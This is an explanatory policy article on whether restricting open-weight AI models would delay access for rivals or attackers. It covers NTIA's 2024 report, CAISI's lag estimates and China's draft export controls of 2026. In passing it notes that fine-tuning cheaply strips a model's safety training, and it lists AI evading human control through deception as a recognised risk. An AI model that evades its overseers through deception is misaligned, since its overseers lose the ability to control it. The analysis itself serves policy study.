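# Would restricting open-weight AI models buy time? US government assessments from 2024 to 2026

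## Open-weight models and what it means to buy time

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model. Meta's Llama is a well-known American example, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, also publish their models' weights. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, which means the companies keep the weights private and sell access to the models, which users query through a server.

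Since 2024 the US government has considered several times whether to restrict the publication of powerful models. The argument for restriction is that a published model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and nobody can take it back. The usual objection is that Chinese developers publish comparable models anyway. If they do, an American restriction can at most delay access to these capabilities, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and whom it affects.

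### What happens when a developer publishes weights

Much of the official thinking on openness goes back to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report treats openness as a matter of degree. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private, or give the weights only to vetted researchers. It can also attach a license that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce.

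Once a model's weights are published, anyone can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training barely covered. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and merging combines several models into one. These methods take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then share the altered copy.

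The developer also can't see what people do with the model when they run it themselves. This privacy is useful to a hospital that wants to keep patient records from outside companies, but criminals get it too. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that it could do so partly because ChatGPT is a closed service. DeepSeek can't monitor its published models in the same way. When US government testers evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, for example, they ran it on cloud hardware of their own choosing (CAISI, 2026). Adapted copies of a model are also much harder to trace than foreign equipment on a cell tower. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

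Publication is also permanent, because people who already have a model can go on sharing it after a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes the file. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA did see one partial exception for very large or heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centers that can receive legal takedown requests. Such requests are little help with smaller models. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device.

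A developer that holds a model back can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Any restriction therefore has to take effect before release, when the evidence is weakest because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

### Who is being delayed?

NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed ones "within months or years", so a restriction would not keep a capability private permanently, but it might postpone two different events.

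A dangerous capability might reach individuals and small groups later than it otherwise would. They could never train a large model, so they depend on models they can download. NTIA discussed them under public safety, where it was concerned about non-experts seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and attackers automating their search for software flaws.

Buying time could also mean that a rival state takes longer to catch up. NTIA discussed this under geopolitics, using the government's term "countries of concern" for states such as China whose access to advanced technology the government treats as a security risk. Such a state could use American weights in its military and intelligence services. Its companies could avoid the cost of training their own models, study the American design, and get part of what US chip export controls are meant to deny them.

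A policy can achieve one of these delays without the other. Suppose a US developer withholds a model, and a Chinese laboratory trains an equal one three months later, gives it to the military, and publishes it five months after that. Withholding the American model has kept the capability from individuals for eight months and from the Chinese state for three. Now suppose a published Chinese model already helps a would-be poisoner as much as the American one would, but the American one is better at recognizing military targets. Withholding the American model would still deny the Chinese military a capability it lacks, but it would not hinder the poisoner.

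Evidence that a restriction would barely slow China does not show that it would be useless against a lone attacker. The two questions have the same answer, however, when a rival openly publishes an equally capable model, because anyone, including a state, can then download it.

### Counting the months

The time bought by a restriction is R − U, where U is the date a US open model would have been released and R is the date a comparable rival open model appears without that release. If R comes before U, the time bought is zero. Because R is the date of an open release, this measures the delay for people who rely on downloads. A state with its own secret model may wait less, as in the example above.

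Let the American developer's planned release fall in month 0.

- A rival, working independently, publishes an equal model in month 8. Withholding buys eight months.
- The rival needs the American weights to get there quickly and would otherwise take 14 months. Withholding buys 14.
- The rival has already published an equal model. Withholding buys nothing, and the marginal risk of the American release (NTIA's term for the risk it adds to what is already available) is correspondingly small.

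R is hard to know because it describes a world in which the American developer did not release its model. Take the rival that needs the weights. If the American developer publishes them, the rival may release its own version two months later, and an observer will conclude that it was only two months behind, even though withholding the weights would have bought 14 months. Such dependence is plausible. NTIA noted that by mid-2024 leading laboratories had already developed models on the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2.

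A rival without the weights can still train its own model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities, which is known as distillation. Overlooking this leads to the opposite error, overestimating the time bought. Distillation works on closed models too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American frontier models. A rival that would need 14 months on its own might need ten with a good supply of outputs. Withholding the weights would then buy ten months, however well the American developer guards them.

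Whether a rival model is "comparable" also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four months overall in May 2026, but by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. A rival model can therefore match a withheld model overall but lag in the one ability that worried the regulator. In that case, withholding the model buys more time than an overall score would suggest.

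If rivals always publish a match for a withheld model eight months later, a standing ban keeps the published state of the art eight months behind where it would have been. Withholding more models does not lengthen that delay.

### Why the Chinese lag is a different number

In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, counting only publicly released models. This figure compares an open Chinese model with the best American models, which are closed, so it does not measure how much time a ban on publishing weights would buy. Such a ban would affect only the American developers who would otherwise publish their weights, and their models may already be behind the Chinese ones.

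At the end of 2026 they were. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the comparison stood like this:

| Model | Access | Score | Weights published | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
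|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US) | Closed | 368 | No | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Open | 337 | November 4 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | Open | 323 | December 1 | 177 |

The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed frontier. Now imagine that the government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo on December 1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the higher score, had by then been available to everyone for 27 days. On this measure the ban would have bought no time at all, and it makes no difference to that result whether the Chinese lag behind closed models is three months or eight. (Ergo could still be the stronger model at some particular dangerous task, which a single overall score would hide.)

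The lag would be a fair estimate of the time bought if the developer of a leading closed model wanted to publish its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. If Anthropic had planned to publish Fable 5.1's weights at that point, stopping it would have bought about 64 days, provided that Moonshot's schedule did not depend on the decision. But Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so there was no release to stop. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's 93 days are those 64 plus the 29 that had passed since Kimi's release.

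The gap between closed and open models gives officials some warning of when a capability they see in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one, which NTIA calls the policymaking runway. This forecast is useful, but it does not measure what a ban on American releases would change.

In 2024, NTIA could still write that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published the same month as NTIA's report, was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. Withholding a model like that might have bought time, though it was unclear how badly Chinese developers needed it. By September 2026, according to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance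 the market demanded. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. A restriction that would buy months in one year can therefore buy no time two years later.

### The agencies and their assessments

NTIA wrote its report because an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required one. The agency asked the public for comments and received 332.

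The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name. Its tasks include comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and looking for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and NTIA's role was to advise the president, so neither body could block a release by itself.

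The center's name has since changed again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an order of September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST's page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center published the evaluations relevant to the Chinese lag under its earlier name, CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

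The main assessments, by date:

- **July 2024.** NTIA finds the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommends monitoring.
- **January 2025.** An export rule on model weights exempts those that developers have published.
- **July 2025.** The AI Action Plan makes the case for American open models.
- **May 2026.** CAISI publishes its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, follows.
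- **November 2026.** The two House committees report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and recommend building an American alternative.

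## The 2024 NTIA report: its test and its recommendation

President Biden required NTIA's report in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. In section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023), he noted that publishing a powerful model's weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". He gave the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA's head, 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

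NTIA opened the consultation on February 21, 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency collected 332 replies and held two public events. It published the report on July 30.

### Which models the report covered

Biden had asked only about "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, developers train such a model on broad data, mostly without human labels, and it works in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It also performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

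- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model with safeguards against these uses still meets the definition. This makes sense for published weights, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

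Within months of Biden signing the order, Meta released Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters are too few to meet the definition's size requirement. On several benchmarks it still beat Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times larger and does meet the requirement. A rule based on the older model's size would therefore have missed a newer model that did better on those benchmarks.

NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the cutoff and found other worrying models below it. Evo, a model for designing proteins and DNA, has about 7 billion. People were already using image generators well under the cutoff to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

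NTIA therefore wanted the government to consider other features too, such as the computing power used in training, the type of data and the model's test results. It did not say whether a better definition should cover more models or fewer. If small models keep improving, a rule has to include more of them. But if training gets cheap enough, a broad rule would apply to so many developers that nobody could enforce it.

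### The test for marginal risk

NTIA set three conditions that a risk must meet to count as marginal, but gave no formula. Suppose, for example, that an American developer wants to publish a model that can find exploitable flaws in 60 out of 100 test programs.

1. The risk must be greater than the risk from closed models. Say an attacker can trick a closed model into finding flaws in 35 of the programs before its developer blocks the account. Those 35 don't count against the open model.
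2. The risk must be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and attacking computer systems, might deal with 20 of the programs. An attacker can already do better than that with the closed model, so here this condition changes nothing.
3. The risk must go beyond what already published open models pose. If the best of them finds flaws in 45 programs, the new model adds 15.

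The marginal risk is therefore 15 programs, even though the model can attack 60. NTIA couldn't estimate such numbers for real cyberattacks. It judged the marginal risk unclear and thought the risk would vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of tricking people.

The condition about published models matters most for the dispute over China. NTIA included it because a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet released. The condition covers published models from any country. If, a week before the American release, a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that finds flaws in 58 of the programs, the American model's marginal risk falls from 15 programs to two. By the same logic, Kimi K3.1 Pro was part of the baseline for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

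However, only models that are already out count in assessing marginal risk. A Chinese release that everyone expects in eight months does not reduce the American model's marginal risk today, but it does limit how long a restriction would help. An official therefore has to weigh the marginal risk together with the time a restriction would buy.

NTIA applied the same three conditions to benefits. If researchers can already download an equally good Chinese model, releasing an American one adds less to what they can study. A regulator who discounts an American model's risks because of foreign releases must also discount its benefits to science.

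Judging releases one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Five successive models might each expose flaws in five more programs. Each increase looks small, but together they give attackers 25 more programs to target. NTIA partly recognized this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one. But its test has no step for adding up these increases, so an official who followed it strictly could approve all five models.

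NTIA considered the condition to be most relevant to restrictions on weights. Other measures can still help after a dangerous model is available. For example, email providers can improve their phishing filters, whichever country the attacker's model came from.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor open models while building up its ability to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

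A restriction could be a ban on publishing certain models, an export control, a license for firms that receive the weights, or a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while looking for problems. NTIA accepted that such restrictions might keep dangerous models from people who would modify them, and might stop countries of concern from building on American work.

NTIA's main objection to restrictions was that they would damage research, because outside researchers use published weights to study how models work and to make them safer. NTIA also thought investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, and that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict their own models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. NTIA did not try to settle the legal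 question. It acknowledged that restrictions on a few narrow classes of model might do less harm than broad ones.

Accepting openness would put the smallest regulatory burden on developers. The government could also promote open models through subsidies or its own purchasing, which NTIA thought could help small businesses and academic researchers. But a hands-off policy would leave officials less able to understand new risks, and promoting open models could make those risks worse.

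Monitoring would preserve the benefits of open models while officials learned which dangers were real, so that they could aim any later measure at a specific danger. Monitoring would also cost money and require companies to hand over information that might include trade secrets. NTIA admitted that a badly run program could use up public funds without reducing the risks much.

NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. In practice, this position favors openness, because developers can keep publishing until the government has what NTIA called "significant evidence of risk". A government that required developers to show that a release was safe could have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. NTIA argued that a ban would also cut off much of the evidence needed to decide.

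NTIA's fact sheet on the report (NTIA, 2024) emphasized openness and described the recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components. Alan Davidson, who then led the agency, told the Associated Press that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier. *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Davidson still had safety concerns but thought NTIA's report took a more balanced view.

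### Collect, evaluate, act

The monitoring program had three steps. First, officials would collect evidence from both closed and open models. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models and to require them where it had the legal authority. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before developers publish the weights. Agencies would do their own research and fund outside work. For each serious risk, they would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and the possible responses.

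Next, officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the warning signs with the thresholds. NTIA wanted the government to hire social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as engineers for this work, because a model's effects depend on who uses it and what for.

Officials would act only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Under the strictest option, the government could bar all public access to a model, even through a paid service. A milder rule would let people use the model on its developer's servers but not download it. The government could also order hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA suggested that existing export law might authorize some of these restrictions, and that Congress could pass new law for the rest. In many cases, though, it expected measures that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on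 dangerous physical materials, to work better.

The thresholds were the least developed part of the plan. NTIA included a sample decision table for weapons only to show how the process might work, and left the real thresholds to specialists. The report does not specify which test result would lead the government to restrict a model.

### The policymaking runway

Under NTIA's plan, tests on closed models would give officials early warning of new capabilities. The plan depends on officials finishing their policy work before a capability they have seen in a closed model reaches an open one.

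Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous skill in January and open models usually follow ten months later, in November. If officials need two months to confirm the result and nine to write a rule, they will finish it in December, when anyone can already download a model with the skill.

NTIA recommended that the government measure the runway and keep measuring it, because its length determines how fast officials have to work. The agency offered no estimate beyond "months or years". In an endnote it quoted figures from the public comments, and they varied widely:

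| Commenter | Estimated delay before open models catch up |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 to 12 months behind OpenAI |
| Stability AI | About 28 months for GPT-2, but only about 8 for GPT-3.5 |
| Meta | No general estimate possible |

The commenters compared different models, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. They also disagreed about how the gap would change. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that it was closing. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought it might widen, citing the rising cost of training and growing secrecy among developers (Withers 2024, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*). EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, said the main obstacle was funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw at any time. An official in mid-2024 therefore couldn't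 know whether the government had six or eighteen months to prepare.

### Late evidence and missing capacity

NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in its plan. The first was that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous capability had been released.

The lag between closed and open models partly solves this problem. If the first model with the capability is closed, the evidence may still arrive before an open model catches up. This works only while closed models stay ahead and officials have enough access to test them properly. Even then, the tests may understate what an open model can do once users have modified it. NTIA said more research was needed on how much difference modification makes.

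The second weakness was that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. NTIA was therefore recommending a policy that the government could not yet carry out. Developers would remain free to publish model weights while the government hired staff and built the tests.

Defenders of the report saw this as a reason to spend money soon. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) that the recommendation was more than "wait and see" because it asked the government to invest in staff and evidence. He also wanted officials to act against harmful uses, for example by enforcing civil rights law, without restricting publication itself.

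Other groups liked how NTIA framed the risks. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi praised NTIA's focus on marginal risk. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that there was too little evidence of new risks to justify restrictions. IBM's research director, Darío Gil, welcomed the report in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*. All three organizations had commented during NTIA's consultation, and IBM had argued for open weights, so their approval is weak evidence that the plan would work.

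Some commenters urged more caution during the consultation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare export controls on open models so that officials could use them quickly if a dangerous biological model appeared, though it did not ask for the controls to be imposed in 2024. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, said developers should first offer a model through a controlled service and publish its weights only once they were confident they could manage the risks. NTIA kept restrictions available as a future option and listed staged release among the forms they could take. But it did not draft a restriction that officials could put into force at short notice, or recommend making developers wait before publishing weights.

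The Johns Hopkins proposal addresses the timing problem more directly than NTIA's plan does, because drafting a rule in advance reduces the time the government needs to act, while measuring the runway only shows how much time it has. In the example above, a rule that officials had already drafted could have taken effect well before November.

### What survived after January 2025

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. Three days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. It does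 not mention open weights or a program to monitor them.

NTIA's report contained no rule to repeal, but Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order ended an instruction that mattered for monitoring. Section 4.2 of the order had told the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans for training powerful models, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. NTIA had cited these reports as a significant step toward better evidence. They could also have given the government more time to prepare, since officials would have learned about some capabilities before the public did.

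Parts of the program continued through the AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had counted on to test leading models and which kept testing after it became CAISI. Its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the measurement NTIA wanted, but it covers one Chinese model at one point in time rather than tracking open models as a whole.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. When developers cooperate, the order gives the government up to an extra month to prepare, which is enough to run tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems but very little for writing a new regulation.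 NTIA had also wanted the government to require audits where it had the authority, but this order only encourages access.

NTIA left others to set the thresholds for restricting open models, and Trump's January 2025 order did not assign anyone that job. CAISI can tell officials that an open model is eight months behind, but without a threshold, officials have no agreed point at which a capability in a closed model should lead them to restrict an open one.

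## How the NTIA report weighed foreign rivals and American restraint

NTIA thought foreign rivals could benefit whether American model weights were published or withheld. Publishing them might help countries such as China build stronger AI. But if those countries can publish equally good models themselves, withholding American weights might achieve little and drive users to the rivals' models. The agency described both dangers at length but did not say which was greater.

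### What American weights could give a rival

A company in a country of concern that downloads a free American model avoids the expense of training a comparable one and can spend the money on products and marketing instead. A government that would have subsidized the training can put the money into other technologies. NTIA also expected developers in these countries to study the weights, learn how American companies design and train their models, and use that knowledge later.

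Armies and intelligence services could run an open-weight model on their own computers, even where network connections are poor, without the American developer ever finding out. NTIA listed target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms among the possible uses. It wrote that some foreign actors were already experimenting with military AI, but called the extra risk from open models unknown.

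The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, to limit the computing power they have for training AI. Published weights offer a way around this. Suppose a model takes 20,000 restricted chips three months to train. A Chinese laboratory with 2,000 of those chips would need about two and a half years. If an American developer publishes the weights, the laboratory can download the trained model instead. It still needs chips to run the model, and many more to serve millions of customers. The chip controls therefore lose much of their effect on training but keep some of their effect on large-scale use.

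Closed models do not keep rivals out completely. OpenAI told NTIA about state-affiliated hackers who had been using ChatGPT. NTIA concluded that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

### The assumption that American models were ahead

A rival gains little from American open-weight models unless they are better than what it already has. NTIA explicitly assumed that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including countries of concern.

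A Chinese laboratory saves training costs by using an American model only if that model beats the best one it can already get. NTIA compared American models with most foreign closed models, which does not show whether they beat the best. It also did not compare them with the open models that foreign developers were publishing. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, reports that Alibaba had been developing its Qwen models since long before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025.

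In its discussion of geopolitics, NTIA named five friendly economies that support open models (South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland), but it referred to rivals only as "countries of concern" and did not name China or any Chinese model. That label hides large differences between the rivals. A country with no laboratory capable of training a large model would gain far more from Llama than China would. NTIA accepted that the importance of American models, compared with a country's own research, would depend on the country, but it did not analyse any particular country.

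### Why holding back might fail

NTIA argued that American restrictions on open-weight models would not end the risks unless other countries with "current or future capacity" to build such models restricted them too.

This argument holds for any permanent restriction but is much less persuasive against one meant to buy time. A country that will be able to build an equal model in three years has "future capacity", yet an American restriction could still delay publication by three years. Unless a foreign release would come soon, the argument does not show that a restriction is nearly useless, and NTIA had no estimate of when such a release would come.

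The agency also expected some restrictions to backfire. If investment and talent moved abroad, rivals could grow stronger, and the United States and its allies could have less control over who gets the weights. NTIA gave no figures for these effects.

NTIA reasoned that if good American models are free, foreign governments and companies may decide not to build their own, since building an AI industry takes data centers, trained people and years of investment. Developing countries may also use fewer models from countries of concern. American developers would then have more influence over how the world uses AI. NTIA hoped this would favor democratic values, but warned that people can also build undemocratic applications on American weights.

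However, NTIA thought that countries with strict rules might be better placed to set international standards, because governments that need an AI law tend to copy an existing one. Openness could therefore reduce US influence over regulation while increasing the use of US models. NTIA did not compare the two effects.

Events in June 2026 gave some support to the worry about adoption. The Commerce Department briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. According to an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license the next day and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. The article also reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control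 risk.

Lawfare treats all three as responses to the American decision. Large models take a long time to train, so the decision can at most have affected when these developers released their models and how they advertised them. The decision also concerned closed models. We cannot tell from the announcements how many customers switched, but they do show that competitors will use an American restriction as a selling point.

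Dependence on a foreign supplier can be hard to undo. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open models with the subsidized telecom equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control over its network. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer cuts off support. But the companies that provide hosting and other services around the model could gain a lasting advantage.

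### When the best open models are Chinese

NTIA's arguments that releasing a model helps rivals and that withholding it is futile both depend on how long a rival would take to publish an equal model without American help. If it would take 14 months, releasing the model saves the rival 14 months of work, and withholding it delays access to a model that good by 14 months for everyone who relies on downloads. If it would take two months, both effects are small. The two arguments therefore can't both be strong for the same model and the same rival.

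By 2026, Chinese developers had already released open models at least as capable as most of those American developers were willing to publish. Open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese ones on tests of coding, agent work and general intelligence, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). In September 2026, Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese models.

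This removes most of the first danger. Chinese companies and the Chinese military save nothing by downloading an American model weaker than one they can get at home, unless it is better at a particular task such as recognizing targets. Chinese developers could still learn from American weights, since a weaker model may contain a technique they have missed. American developers can now study Chinese weights for the same reason, and American companies save training costs by building on them, whereas NTIA had worried about American models helping China.

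The connection with chip controls has changed even more. Graham Webster of Stanford University explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese start-ups do not have enough advanced chips to serve all their users and train their next models at the same time. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models on their own hardware. Webster also lists another benefit of publishing, the attention from investors and engineers that followed DeepSeek's success.

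*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the Chinese government's support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders think leaves the country about two years behind. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimize their hardware for. NTIA feared in 2024 that American open weights would undermine the chip controls, but by 2026 the controls were giving Chinese developers a reason to publish their own weights.

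The controls have still helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An August 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that Chinese open models expose the limits of a strategy based on denying access to technology, because models spread much more easily than physical goods. Both assessments can be right, because chip controls can slow the training of new Chinese models but cannot stop anyone from downloading those already released.

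NTIA's original assumption would be true again if an American company published one of its best closed models. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was still ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open model. Publishing Fable's weights would give Chinese developers a better model than any they had released and let them skip the training that chip controls make difficult. A rule that covered only models clearly ahead of the best foreign open model would prevent this without restricting a model like Amazon's Ergo.

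### What Beijing says about open models

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 by calling on attendees to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Moonshot had published Kimi K3 the day before. Within a day, the model replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The speech and the release could suggest that Beijing had committed itself to open weights.

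Webster thinks this is a misreading. The second of Xi's four "views" on AI was to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Chinese leaders routinely pair development with security, and Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

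The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights if it wants to. Webster therefore infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He examines what might change their minds about a future model:

- **Dissent.** He doubts that open models threaten Communist Party rule. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and watch what they post, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.
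- **Cyberattacks.** A model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to a Chinese model would damage the country's reputation. But attackers also need skill and computing power, and China already considers itself vulnerable, so officials might wait longer than outsiders expect.
- **Biological or chemical weapons.** A convincing demonstration could lead to new controls. Officials might also settle for filtering dangerous material out of the training data or making the model refuse certain requests.

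Chinese officials may also feel that they can wait. People in Silicon Valley usually estimate that leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, and several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably run into any extraordinary danger first. He suggests that officials may expect this to give them time to block a release.

Chinese officials were already considering restrictions when Xi spoke. Reuters had reported earlier that month that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, likened the plan to the controls that Washington had just imposed on Anthropic and then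 lifted.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

Three months later, on October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed formal rules in a joint notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad.

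Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported the ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua, and the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives further detail. Together they describe these rules:

| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export banned |
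| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Export banned |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Export restricted |
| Open-sourcing AI technology | Automatic license, almost immediately |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Not covered |
| Foreign use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |

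Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. Catherine Thorbecke was less alarmed in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

The evidence so far fits Thorbecke's view better. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which said that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 19 days after the draft appeared. However, these companies faced temporary registration rules, and the final ones could be stricter. Automatic licensing also makes it easier for officials to refuse a release later, because each release needs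 a license.

The draft resembles the system Cheung and Wang described in August, in which companies would release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Under such a system, Chinese developers could keep publishing strong general models while the government withheld a few with dangerous specialized abilities.

### Would China match American restraint?

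Nothing in the Chinese debate suggests that Beijing would withhold models because Washington had done so. The ministry described the draft as routine and aimed at no particular country. In Webster's account, officials weigh the security risks of a release against its economic and reputational benefits. An American decision to withhold an open model would hardly change the risks to China, but it would increase the benefits because a Chinese release would face less competition. By this reasoning, American restraint alone would make Chinese restraint slightly less likely.

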